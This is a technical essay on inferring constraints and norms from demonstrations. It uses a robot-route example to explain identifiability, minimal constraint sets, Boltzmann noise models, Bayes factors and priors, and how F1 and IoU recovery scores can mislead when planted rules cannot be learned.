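Every identifiable planted rule is also binding. If a planted rule is non-binding, removing it from the planted list doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so both lists are consistent with the demonstrations, though only one contains the rule. But a binding rule isn't always identifiable, as the kitchen example shows. A designer can use the removal test to check whether a rule affected the demonstrator, but an observer may see that effect and still be unable to tell which rule caused it.

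An observer can identify a ban on a place exactly when some trajectory better than the demonstrated one passes through that place and otherwise only through places the observer knows to be safe. If every better trajectory through the place also crosses another place of unknown status, bans on those other places would explain the behaviour equally well. Only a visit can show that a place is safe, because a ban on an unvisited place never contradicts the demonstrations. If the robot had once passed through the archive on a different errand, the same trips through the corridor would prove that the kitchen is forbidden.

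An equivalence class consists of all the rule sets that predict the same behaviour in a stated set of tasks. For the single task of reaching the goal by one of the six routes, the 12 consistent rule sets form one equivalence class. The class depends on the tasks. If the corridor closed, 6 of the sets would send the robot through the loading dock, 3 would send it over the roof, and 3 would leave it no permitted route. But closing the corridor wouldn't show whether the rules forbid the kitchen, the archive or both, since every set in the class would still block the route that runs through both rooms.

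### The feasible cost set

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to constrained Markov decision processes. Because many cost functions can explain a demonstrator's policy, they try to recover a set of them instead of choosing one. Of the cost functions that would make that policy optimal, this "feasible cost set" contains only those that penalise the fewest state-action pairs.

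The analysis describes this set using the reward advantage of an action, which is the total reward the agent would get by taking the action once and then following the demonstrator's policy, minus what it would get by following that policy from the start. A positive advantage means the demonstrator passed up an action that would have earned more reward. With a hard constraint, the analysis sorts every action in every state into one of three cases.

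| Case | Demonstrator takes the action | Reward advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | Yes | Any | Zero |
| Constraint-violating | No | Positive | Positive |
| Non-critical | No | Zero or negative | Zero |

If choosing a route counts as one action, the corridor is expert-consistent. The lawn, the server room and the route through the kitchen and archive have advantages of 2, 1 and 0.5, so they are constraint-violating. The loading dock and the roof have advantages of −2 and −6, so they are non-critical and are permitted under every cost function in the set.

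For hard constraints, the "feasible cost set" does not contain every explanation, despite its name. Its members all forbid exactly the same actions and differ only in how large a cost they put on each one, which makes no difference to behaviour when the budget is zero. The set therefore doesn't capture the uncertainty about the loading dock. If the planted cost function penalises the loading dock, it explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but is excluded from the set because it penalises more actions than it needs to.

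Yue and colleagues also cover soft constraints, assuming the demonstrator's policy is deterministic. They show that if any single action would bring more reward than the demonstrator's own, the demonstrator must have used up its cost budget exactly. This is complementary slackness again, since a demonstrator with budget left could have used some of it on the better action. The better action must then have a higher cost than the demonstrator incurs from the same state, so that taking it would exceed the budget.

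The three cases assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy in every state where it has one, including states it never reaches. This knowledge could even settle whether the robot is forbidden to enter the kitchen or the archive. If someone put the robot down in the kitchen, it would go on through the archive if only entering the kitchen were forbidden, but turn back if the archive were forbidden. Policy estimates from real trajectories contain no such information about places the demonstrator avoids.

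The 2024 preprint treats ties inconsistently. According to its informal explanation, if another policy earns the same reward as the demonstrator's but takes a different path, that path must violate a constraint. But Lemma 4.3, which states the three cases, classes an untaken action with an advantage of exactly zero as non-critical. If the loading dock cost 6, like the corridor, it would be forbidden under the informal explanation but permitted under the lemma.

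The lemma fits the paper's definition better than the informal explanation does. A demonstrator who picks one of two equally good routes is optimal whether or not the other is forbidden, so an observer can't infer a ban. Chou and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only strictly better trajectories. The informal explanation would be reasonable if the demonstrator were known to alternate between equally good routes, because never using the loading dock would then be surprising. Yue, Li and Liu (2025) published the later conference version under the same title as the preprint.

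### The smallest set as a default

The preference for penalising as little as possible goes back to Scobee and Sastry. They assume that the demonstrator chooses each permitted trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so forbidding one trajectory makes all the others more probable. Scobee and Sastry use this to add constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

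For the six routes, their model initially gives the corridor a probability of 8%. Forbidding the lawn raises this to 18%, forbidding the server room to 36%, and forbidding either the kitchen or the archive to 88%. Bans on the loading dock and the roof would add the remaining 12 points. The last gain counts as evidence only if the demonstrator sometimes takes inferior routes, which an optimal demonstrator never does.

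Under this model, banning anything the demonstrator did not do can only make the demonstrations more probable, so without some restraint the method would ban everything else. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the restraint as a penalty on the number of constraints, with an adjustable weight. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the same method as starting from an empty set and treating all constraint sets as equally likely beforehand. On that description, the probabilities do not favour small sets, and the result is small only because the search starts with no constraints and stops early.

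In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues say that methods look for the smallest constraint set that best explains the data in order to guarantee identifiability. This uses "identifiability" in a different sense from the one above. The convention can make a method return one answer, but the other consistent answers could still be true. It doesn't always produce a single answer either. In the robot example, there are two smallest consistent sets, each with three bans. One bans the lawn, the server room and the kitchen, and the other bans the archive instead of the kitchen. The method must choose between them arbitrarily.

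If a testbed's planted list contains even one non-binding rule, deleting that rule gives a smaller list that explains the same behaviour. A method that follows the convention and finds a smallest set therefore can't return the planted list. For example, the robot's designer planted five bans, but the smallest sets have three.

There is still a good case for minimality. The largest consistent set forbids every place the demonstrator did not visit, nearly always without evidence. An agent that adopted it could only retrace the demonstrator's steps, so it would be useless in a new task. Each ban in a smallest set is included because the demonstrator would have behaved differently without it. Minimality is also a plausible assumption, since most places and actions are permitted.

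Liu and colleagues themselves depart from this reasoning when they introduce their robot environments, saying that if no expert has visited a place, it is reasonable to infer that the place is unsafe. That inference would rule out the roof, although the robot had an obvious reason to avoid it anyway. The inference is sound only if the demonstrator would have gained by visiting the place.

The objections to minimality are strongest where a mistake is dangerous. The smallest rule sets consistent with the demonstrations tend to permit the most, and an agent that relies on one will treat the loading dock as open. If the corridor closes, the agent will go through the dock and break a real rule. Non-binding rules are also common, so there is little reason to expect the true list to be the shortest.

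A smallest set can also be wrong when every planted rule is binding. Suppose a seventh route, also costing 5.5, runs through a canteen and then the same archive, and the designer has forbidden the kitchen and the canteen. Both bans are binding, because removing either would change the robot's route. But a single ban on the archive would also explain why the robot avoids the kitchen and canteen routes, so the smallest set contains only that ban. It wrongly forbids the archive and misses both real bans.

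The answer also depends on whether the observer counts rooms or cells on a map. The archive needs one ban and the kitchen and canteen need two when rooms are the unit, but a large archive may need more bans than two small rooms if the observer counts cells. Counting cells also favours thin barriers, because forbidding a line of cells across a forbidden room may be enough to explain why a demonstrator walks around it. The smallest set of bans will then leave the rest of the room open.

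Methods designed to find the smallest set often miss it. Liu and colleagues tested four methods on maps of 7 by 7 cells with four different planted constraints. Most of the methods learned a policy close to the demonstrator's, but the constraints they recovered were usually larger than the planted ones, even for the two methods whose training penalised large constraints. The experiment was meant to show how well the methods recover the least restrictive constraint, and it used the planted map as the standard, which is right only if every planted cell is binding.

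A smallest set of inferred bans is a reasonable summary of what the behaviour gives grounds to believe, provided the observer also reports any equally small alternatives. But it is a poor guide to what an agent may do in places the demonstrator had no reason to enter, such as the loading dock. The agent needs to know that the dock's status is undetermined, and a plain list of bans doesn't show this.

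### Methods based on optimality conditions

Methods that use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions analyse the demonstration itself rather than alternatives to it. A constraint with a multiplier of zero drops out of the equations, so these methods are subject to the same limits on what behaviour can reveal. They differ in what they assume about the rest of the space.

The method of Papadimitriou and Li assumes straight boundaries. When the number of boundaries is unknown, it starts with none and adds one at a time. After each addition it measures how far the demonstrations still are from satisfying the conditions, and it stops when a further boundary brings little improvement. A non-binding boundary brings no improvement, so there is no reason to add it. This has much the same effect as the minimality convention.

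A straight boundary also divides the whole space in two, so once the method has inferred one from a few points of contact, it has classified every state, however far from the demonstrations. Papadimitriou and Li compared their method with an earlier one that recognises only rectangular areas around the demonstrated paths as safe. With ten demonstrations, theirs recovered much more of the safe region and wrongly classified about the same share of the unsafe region as safe. But the true boundaries in that test were straight, as their method assumes. If a boundary curved away beyond the last point of contact, the method would still extend a straight line and misclassify the states between the line and the true boundary.

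Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) show how much knowing a constraint's form can help. In one set of tests, their method is given everything about the constraint except one number, such as how far back a robot may go. From one demonstration by a simulated two-legged runner, it estimated this limit at −2.98 (the true value was −3). For a four-legged robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which would forbid some permitted ground. The paper links this error to a demonstration that was further from satisfying the optimality conditions; a demonstrator that stops short of its limit makes the limit look tighter than it is.

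Their main method represents the constraint with a neural network instead of assuming a known form. The network gives each state and action a number, which is positive if the combination is unsafe. Part of the training applies the optimality conditions to the demonstrations, and a further term discourages strongly negative numbers along the demonstrated path. This term in effect assumes that the demonstrator was close to the limit most of the time, which is plausible if the constraint is binding but wrong if it isn't.

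Since every demonstrated state is safe, this part of the training gives the network little information about what is unsafe. The main earlier method solves this with additional recordings from agents that may have broken the constraint. Collecting such recordings in the real world would mean letting a robot behave dangerously, so Zhang and colleagues generate the missing trajectories in a model instead.

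The method learns a model of how the system moves from the demonstrations. It then takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, makes 64 versions with random changes to the actions, and uses the model to predict where each version would lead. It adds to each result an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step, because an altered stretch might gain reward now by ending in a bad position. It keeps the versions that do better than the demonstration.

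This applies the argument about better trajectories to short stretches. Zhang and colleagues prove that each version that does better must break the constraint in at least one step if the demonstrator is fully optimal and the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. They acknowledge that these conditions won't hold exactly in practice.

The proof shows only that at least one of the 24 steps is unsafe, but training pushes the average of the network's numbers over all 24 above a positive margin. If the altered stretch passed through the kitchen and the archive, the network could meet this requirement by marking either or both as unsafe, regardless of which was actually forbidden. Zhang and colleagues defend the average as easier to train on, and report that a large share of the states in the selected stretches were unsafe. That makes the average a reasonable choice in their environments,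 but if the forbidden area were a single narrow strip, the network could also mark the safe ground around it, unless a demonstration had passed there.

On five simulated robots, agents using the learned constraints violated constraints in 35% to 97% fewer time steps than agents using those from the main earlier method. Two of the tasks suited the approach better than others because the constraint limits forward speed and the reward increases with it, so almost any improvement on the demonstration runs into the limit. Even in these two tasks, one robot had about 3 violating steps in 1,000 and the other had 74.

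Some regions lie neither on a demonstration nor on any better version of one. For the five-route robot, these would be the loading dock and the roof. The network is not trained on these regions, so its numbers there depend on how it extrapolates from the states it was trained on. Chou and colleagues' program would leave these regions undetermined, and the minimality convention would permit them. The network marks each as safe or unsafe, and its output looks the same with or without evidence.

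## When the absence of an action is evidence of a prohibition

An observer can learn nothing from the robot's trips about whether the loading dock and the roof are forbidden as long as three assumptions hold: the robot always takes the best permitted route, any combination of places may be forbidden, and the observer has no reason to think that one ban makes another more likely. Relaxing any of these assumptions allows the observer to infer some non-binding rules, but those inferences depend on what the observer assumes instead.

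### Demonstrators who sometimes take a worse route

Real demonstrators don't always choose the best option. Many methods allow for this with the exponential model that Scobee and Sastry use, which gives each permitted route the probability

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{-\beta \cdot \text{cost}}}{\sum_{\text{permitted routes}} e^{-\beta \cdot \text{cost}}} .$$

This is called a Boltzmann distribution. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the best route. At $\beta = 0$ all permitted routes are equally likely, and for very large $\beta$ the demonstrator almost always takes the one with the lowest cost. The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which gives "maximum-entropy" methods their name. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) explains that the observer assumes only that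 the demonstrator is trying to do well within its constraints.

Take $\beta = 1$ and suppose the observer already knows that the lawn, the server room and the roof are forbidden. If the loading dock is forbidden too, the robot takes the corridor every time. If the dock is permitted, the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.88 and the dock with probability 0.12. Each trip through the corridor is therefore 1/0.88, or about 1.135, times as probable with the ban as without it. This ratio is the Bayes factor in favour of the ban. If the trips are independent, their factors multiply. For a route that costs $d$ more than the corridor, the factor after $N$ corridor trips is

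$$\text{Bayes factor} = \left(1 + e^{-\beta d}\right)^N .$$

The table applies this formula to each ban in turn, taking the other three as known.

| Ban | Cost compared with the corridor | Factor per trip | Trips needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 2 less | 8.4 | 2 |
| Server room | 1 less | 3.7 | 3 |
| Loading dock | 2 more | 1.135 | 24 |
| Roof | 6 more | 1.0025 | about 1,210 |

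Inferring the roof ban takes so many trips because a robot that was free to use the roof would do so only about once in 400 trips. If the dock were permitted, it would take slightly more trips, about 1,370, because some of the robot's lapses would then take it to the dock.

Under this model, every rule about a possible route is at least slightly binding, because lifting any of the four bans would change the robot's behaviour a little. The removal test therefore no longer divides the rules into two groups. The evidence for a ban shrinks steadily as the forbidden option gets worse.

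Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) use the same reasoning in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* to estimate how confident an observer should be in an inferred constraint. Let $\Phi$ be the probability that a demonstrator who was not subject to the constraint would break it in one demonstration. The Bayes factor after $N$ demonstrations without a breach is $1/(1-\Phi)^N$. If $p$ is the probability that the observer gave the constraint beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

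$$P(\text{constraint} \mid \text{no breach in } N \text{ demonstrations}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-\Phi)^N (1-p)} .$$

The calculation assumes that there is at most one constraint and that the method has already picked out the right candidate. Stocking and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes too slow without these assumptions.

If $\Phi$ is zero, the Bayes factor stays at 1 however many demonstrations there are. Noise therefore doesn't help detect a rule that nothing triggers or a rule against a physically impossible action. For example, a car whose engine is too weak to accelerate at 6 m/s² can't do so even by mistake.

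### How maximum-entropy methods use absences

At each step, Scobee and Sastry's method forbids whatever has the largest $\Phi$ among the candidates that no demonstration contradicts. In one test, agents crossed a 9 by 9 grid from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner. One planted constraint banned moving diagonally up and to the left. The method did not infer this ban from 100 demonstrations, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even without the ban.

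The method stops adding constraints when another one would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the observed behaviour. It measures the gap by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and observed distributions of trajectories are the same. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but that number determines how informative the absence of an action is.

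In the robot example, if every trip goes through the corridor, the divergence is $-\ln P(\text{corridor})$. Once the method has forbidden the lawn and the server room, forbidding the dock lowers the divergence by 0.127, and then forbidding the roof lowers it by 0.002. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the method would forbid the dock and permit the roof. It would do so after a single trip, when the Bayes factor for the dock ban is only 1.135, and also after a thousand. Their tests showed a similar problem with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold. The predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

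McPherson and colleagues extend the method to environments where moves can go wrong. In their grid, a move has a 10% chance of slipping in a random direction, so a demonstrator can end up in a dangerous cell by accident. A constraint on a cell is therefore a limit on the probability of entering it. A stricter limit always makes the demonstrations at least as probable, so the method selects the strictest one they satisfy. It treats the absence of riskier moves as a sign that they are forbidden, although the demonstrator may not have needed them.

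In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations, the first few inferred constraints greatly improved the fit and the fifth was also correct. The sixth missed the true constraints outside the area that the demonstrators had covered and wrongly forbade something on the edge of that area. The model is most likely to make such a mistake at the edge because a noisy agent would stray just beyond its usual paths more often than it would wander far away, so the absence of short excursions is stronger evidence of a prohibition.

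### When the assumed noise is wrong

If the observer assumes $\beta = 1$ but the robot is more careful, with $\beta = 2$, the observer calculates a Bayes factor of 20 for the dock ban after 24 trips. The correct factor is 1.5, and would reach 20 only after about 165 trips. If the robot never takes a worse route at all, the correct factor stays at 1 however many trips it makes, while the observer's figure keeps growing. An observer with a fixed value of $\beta$ therefore overestimates the evidence more when the demonstrator is better.

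The mistake is easy to make because papers often omit $\beta$ from their notation. Scobee and Sastry leave it out, assuming that the reward function is scaled to account for it. This is mathematically harmless, since doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, but it means that the choice of units can matter. An optimal robot takes the same route whether its costs are in minutes or seconds. But suppose a method fixes $\beta$ at 1, and a route that takes two minutes longer never appears in the demonstrations. The method will treat that absence as much weaker evidence of a prohibition if it measures the extra time as 120 seconds instead of 2 minutes.

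The observer can't always learn the noise from the same demonstrations. A careful robot with no dock ban and a careless robot with a dock ban both take the corridor every time. Suppose the observer knows about the other three bans and thinks it equally likely that the robot is perfect or that it follows the model with $\beta = 1$. The Bayes factor for the dock ban then never exceeds 2, however many trips the observer sees, because a perfect robot would take the corridor every time even without the ban.

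Other behaviour can help if it involves choices between options known to be permitted. In Scobee and Sastry's test with people, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward function came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so it reflected how much their paths normally varied. The method detected the obstacle in the middle of the space, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere.

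Multiplying the factors also requires each trip to be an independent choice. A robot that plans its route once and then repeats it makes only one choice, not 24. An error by the observer can cause the same problem. Stocking and colleagues say that the randomness in their model represents uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward function. If the observer misjudges how much using the dock lowers the reward, perhaps because of a steep ramp the observer doesn't know about, the error is the same on every trip. Twenty-four trips through the corridor would then be hardly more informative than one.

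### Which rules are possible

The earlier conclusions about the robot assumed that its designer could forbid or permit each place separately. Suppose instead that the rules can forbid only whole categories of places. The lawn and the roof are outdoors, the server room and the loading dock are for staff only, and the corridor is neither. Two possible bans give four possible rule sets, and only the set with both bans is consistent with the robot's behaviour. The detour around the lawn shows that outdoor places are forbidden, so the roof must be forbidden too. The detour around the server room shows that staff-only places are forbidden, including the loading dock. Similarly, if rules can forbid tiles only by colour, a demonstrator's detour around one red tile shows that every red tile is forbidden, including those the demonstrator never came near.

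This is consistent with the earlier result that every identifiable planted rule is binding. The planted rule is now the ban on outdoor places, and removing it would send the robot across the lawn. The roof was undetermined before because some consistent rule sets forbade the lawn but not the roof. The new language can't express such a set. The demonstrations are the same, so the extra knowledge comes entirely from restricting what the rules can be.

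Scobee and Sastry use this kind of generalisation. Their method can forbid a single state, a single action, or a feature, meaning every state-action pair that has some property. In the 9 by 9 grid, some cells had a property labelled green or blue, and the first constraint the method selected forbade one of these properties everywhere.

Mixing broad and narrow rules in one language causes difficulties, because a broad rule forbids more and so tends to make the demonstrations more probable. Stocking and colleagues warn that a larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's imperfections, which makes regions of different sizes hard to compare. They avoid this in their main test by dividing the space into 100 cells of equal size. There is no obvious equivalent of equal-sized cells for rules such as "no outdoor places" and "keep off the lawn".

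Adding to the list of possible rules can also make a binding rule unidentifiable. If the designer can impose obligations as well as prohibitions, a single duty to pass through the corridor would explain every trip. The observer could then no longer conclude that the lawn and the server room are banned, though both bans had seemed certain. A rule is identifiable only relative to a list of possible rules, and if the true rules aren't on that list, the observer may be certain and wrong.

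### Prior beliefs

The Bayes factor multiplies the observer's prior odds of a ban, so even a factor of 20 raises a belief of 5% only to 51%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner gives each possible norm a probability of 5% at the start and adopts it at 95%, which requires a factor of 361. With the $\beta = 1$ robot, reaching that factor would take 47 trips for the dock ban and about 2,380 for the roof ban.

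If the demonstrator is optimal, an observer who considers each place separately learns nothing about whether the roof is forbidden. Someone who already thinks most buildings forbid access to the roof will probably be right, but they didn't learn this from the robot's behaviour.

An observer who thinks that rules come in groups can learn about a place the robot had no reason to visit, such as the roof. Suppose building managers are equally likely to be strict or lax. A strict manager forbids each outdoor place with probability 0.9, and a lax one with probability 0.1, so the roof initially has a 0.5 probability of being forbidden. The detour around the lawn proves that the lawn is forbidden, which raises the probability of a strict manager to 0.9. The probability of a roof ban then rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. This is a weaker form of the category rule, and it is only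 as reliable as the assumption about managers.

A prior can help when there are few demonstrations but do harm when there are more. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) describes a test where the rules dictate the order of the steps in a task. With few demonstrations, a prior that favoured long sequences recovered more of the correct order than an alternative prior did. With more demonstrations, the alternative recovered the rule exactly, but the prior that favoured long sequences still failed to do so with 30 demonstrations.

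People also seem to combine priors with beliefs about what someone wants. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 Americans about someone walking along a street with crumpled paper in their hand. Some participants estimated how likely it was that a norm against littering existed, that the walker wanted to drop the paper, and that the walker would do so in various circumstances. Others estimated the likelihood of the norm after learning what the walker did. They became more confident that the norm existed if the walker held on to the paper, and less confident if the walker dropped it.

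A Bayesian model with both norms and desires, built from the first group's estimates, made predictions that correlated at 0.93 with the second group's judgements, compared with 0.46 for a model without desires. But in a similar scenario about returning a tray in a restaurant, a model with desires and no norms did as well as the full one, so support for this account of human reasoning is mixed.

Participants' estimates of what the walker wanted also depended on whether the norm existed. This is a problem for any method that treats the demonstrator's goals as known and separate from the rules. People who have grown up with a norm against littering may no longer want to litter. The ban then doesn't constrain what they do, so the fact that they don't litter is weak evidence that it exists.

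### Reading every absence as a ban

An observer who reads too much into the absence of an action will infer rules that don't exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's apple-gathering experiment shows how this happens. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", know the planted norms with certainty. A learner watches them for 300 steps and updates its belief in each of the 68 possible norms after every step. The norms include bans on moving when the river is too dirty or taking apples in certain places, and duties to clean the river or pay someone. The table gives results averaged over 13 runs, a quarter of the way through each run and at the end.

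| Planted norms | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

With more observations, the learner finds more of the planted norms but also more false ones. The final averages imply roughly 9 to 12 false norms in every row, though this is only an estimate because a ratio of averages can differ from an average of ratios. Precision is lowest with one planted norm, mainly because the number of false norms is similar but there is only one true norm to find. A test with no planted norms would show most clearly how many false norms the learner infers, but the published table gives only zeros for that case. Precision is zero there if the learner adopts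 even one norm, and recall is undefined.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan inspected the runs and found that the learner often treated a state as forbidden because the agents always avoided it. For example, it inferred a rule that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The river seldom got that dirty because the cleaner had a duty to clean it. They call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" and say that a better learner should recognise them.

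The assumed noise probably makes the problem worse. The learner assumes that agents follow a Boltzmann distribution with $\beta = 1$, although the experienced agents always choose the action their planning rates highest. Breaking a norm carries a penalty of 1, equal to the value of an apple. If an agent has five equally good actions and one would break a possible norm, each choice of one of the other four multiplies the learner's odds that the norm exists by about 1.14. After 44 such choices, the learner's belief in the norm rises from 5% to 95%. Three agents make 900 choices in 300 steps, so an action that they avoid for some unrelated reason can easily look forbidden.

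The learner also uses a shortcut called a mean-field approximation, which updates its belief in each norm separately, based on how probable the behaviour would be if that norm were the only one. This prevents "explaining away", in which finding one cause for an observation makes other causes less likely. For example, the robot's avoidance of the route through the kitchen and the archive shows that at least one of the two is forbidden. If each had a 5% chance of being forbidden beforehand, the probability for each should rise to 51%. But either ban alone would fully explain the avoidance, so a learner that considers them separately becomes nearly certain of both.

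Other methods share this weakness. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020), which looks for norms in records of political events, compares each possible norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. It uses odds because several norms can hold at once. But testing each norm separately in this way would count the same detour in full toward both the kitchen and the archive.

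The approximation may even have contributed to the inferred ban on moving beside a dirty river. If that ban were the only norm, agents would have a reason to keep the river clean, so cleaning could count as evidence for the ban even though the cleaner's duty already explains it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say the approximation makes the learner tend to adopt logically overlapping norms. Many of their candidate norms overlap. A cleaner who must act when the river is more than 30% dirty also satisfies six other candidates with thresholds from 35% to 60%. An agent who may not take any apples from other agents' territory also obeys eight narrower candidates, which ban taking them only when there are few other apples nearby. A learner that adopted all five planted norms and these 14 implied norms would have a precision of only 0.26, even though the experienced agents were bound by all 19. Some of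 the "false" norms in the results may therefore be harmless repetitions, but the ban at 55% dirt is a real mistake.

An absence can also make a real duty look as if it doesn't exist. The farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples but had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this obligation was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a learner should distinguish agents who try and fail to meet an obligation from agents who have none.

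Mistaken prohibitions can become real ones if the observers are also participants. In another experiment, three learners watched one another with no experienced agent present, and tried obeying norms they thought might exist. They came to agree on norms that nobody had planted. One of the most frequent was a ban on moving when the river was more than 60% dirty, which apparently appeared in 8 of the 13 runs. (The published table gives "0.61%", but 8/13 is 0.615, so the percentage sign seems to be a mistake.) Once the agents obey such a norm because they believe in it, an observer would be correct to infer it.

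### Norm identification through plan recognition

Oren and Meneguzzi's method treats absences as prohibitions without any model of noise. It compares what an agent did with other plans for the same goal, and marks anything that appears only in the other plans as a potential prohibition. The plans come from a library, which the method assumes the observer and the agents share. The library breaks each task into smaller ones. For example, a journey consists of buying a ticket, getting to the airport and flying.

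The basic method ignores the cost of the alternative plans, so for the robot with five routes it would list all four places the robot did not visit as forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost produce false prohibitions and leave the problem to future work. Accounting for costs would bring their method closer to one that considers only better trajectories, which would list only the lawn and the server room.

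A second version of the method tolerates occasional violations by counting the evidence for and against each possible norm. It accepts an obligation only if at least one observation supports it, but it accepts a prohibition without any support, as long as no agent has done the forbidden thing. It would therefore forbid going to a place that lies on none of the alternative plans, because nobody went there.

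Oren and Meneguzzi also describe a false prohibition that can arise even if all actions cost the same. Suppose the rules on a grid forbid cells (0,1) and (1,1), the only ways into cell (0,0). No compliant agent ever enters (0,0), so the method lists it as forbidden too. They argue that this doesn't matter in practice because a compliant agent couldn't get there anyway, which is true as long as the map and the rules stay the same. If someone opened another way into (0,0), an agent using the inferred norms would stay out for no reason.

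In the five-route example, the method's list of prohibitions would match the designer's exactly, giving a precision and recall of 1. The match would be luck, because if the designer had not banned the roof, the robot would still have taken the corridor and the method would have returned the same four bans, one of them false.

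## How recovery scores penalise methods for unlearnable rules

In the five-route example, a method that returns only the two bans the trips support scores much worse than one that forbids every unvisited place.

### The ceiling on recovery scores

Suppose the designer plants $n$ rules and the demonstrations make $k$ of them identifiable. A method that returns exactly those $k$ rules has drawn every conclusion the evidence allows about the planted rules and made no mistakes. Every rule on its list is a planted one, so

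$$\text{precision} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+k}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

For the robot, $k = 2$ and $n = 4$, so a method that keeps to the evidence has at best a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5, an F1 of 0.67 and an intersection over union of 0.5. A method can exceed this ceiling only by a lucky guess, as the method that bans everything unseen does when it scores 1 on all four measures.

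The highest possible score depends on how many non-binding rules the designer writes down. Suppose the designer also banned six places that were even less attractive than the roof. The robot would still take the corridor and the method would still return the same two bans, but its recall would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.33.

A binding rule can also lower the ceiling if the observer can't tell which rule caused the detour. With the sixth route, through the kitchen and the archive, two of the designer's five planted bans are identifiable, so the ceiling is 0.4 on recall and 0.57 on F1. A method that returns a smallest consistent set has to pick one of the two rooms. Its F1 is 0.75 if it picks the kitchen and 0.5 if it picks the archive. Picking at random therefore averages 0.625, which is better than the 0.57 from leaving both out.

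### Why guessing pays

The loading dock and the roof can each be forbidden or permitted, so the same demonstrations could come from four different planted lists. A method has to return the same answer for all four. The table gives each of the two methods' F1 score for each list.

| Planted bans besides the lawn and the server room | F1 of the method that returns only identifiable bans | F1 of the method that bans everything unseen |
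|---|---|---|
| Loading dock and roof | 0.67 | 1 |
| Loading dock only | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Roof only | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.85 |

If each open ban is a coin toss, the method that bans everything has the higher average F1. Intersection over union gives the same order, with means of 0.75 and 0.71. The difference comes from the two middle cases, where exactly one of the open bans is real and each method makes one error. The method that bans everything adds a false ban but also identifies one more real ban than the other method, which misses it. F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a place unbanned. The share of the five places labelled correctly does, and on that measure both methods average 0.8.

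A guess can raise F1 on average even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding a rule to the list raises the denominator of F1, $|P| + |L|$, by 1. If the rule is a planted one, it also raises the numerator, $2\,|P \cap L|$, by 2. A guess therefore raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than roughly half the current F1, so methods with lower scores can gain from less likely guesses. For Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, with its F1 of about 0.44, adding a norm with a 25% chance of being real would raise the score on average.

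The effect can be large on a bigger map. Suppose the demonstrations prove 20 bans and leave 100 places undetermined, 30 of which are forbidden. A method that returns only the 20 proven bans has an F1 of 0.57. A method that also forbids all 100 undetermined places has an F1 of 0.59, although 70 of its bans are false. If only 10 of the 100 were forbidden, the first method would score 0.80 and the second 0.40, so the second method does well only when designers forbid many of the undetermined places.

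Some real methods treat everything unseen as unsafe. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes one, published by Lindner and colleagues in 2024, which allows a learner to act only as a weighted mixture of the safe behaviours that demonstrators have shown. With this method, the observer doesn't need to know what reward the demonstrators were after, but the survey warns that the learner may perform very poorly on new tasks. A recovery score would reveal this weakness only if the testbed contained many undetermined places that the designer had left open.

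### How rankings can reverse

Unlearnable rules can distort a comparison even if no method guesses about them. Suppose the robot has run other errands through three more places, so the observer knows those places are permitted. One method returns only the ban on the lawn. Another returns the bans on the lawn and the server room but also bans the three places the robot has visited. Neither returns a rule about the loading dock or the roof.

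| Method's list | F1 against the 2 identifiable bans | F1 against all 4 planted bans |
|---|---|---|
| One true ban, no false ones | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Two true bans, three false ones | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The method with no false bans wins if only identifiable rules count but loses if all planted rules count, even though both methods' outputs are the same in the two columns. The two extra planted rules add 2 to the denominator of both scores, so the length of a method's own list matters less and false bans lower its score by less. With only one extra rule, the methods would have tied at 0.5.

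Intersection over union reverses the ranking of methods in the same cases, because it always ranks results as F1 does. Precision and recall don't reverse the ranking when reported separately, because precision doesn't depend on how many rules the designer planted, and recall shrinks by the same factor, $k/n$, for every method that doesn't guess. Readers can't detect the reversal in a paper that gives only F1 or only intersection over union, because they can't work out precision and recall from either one.

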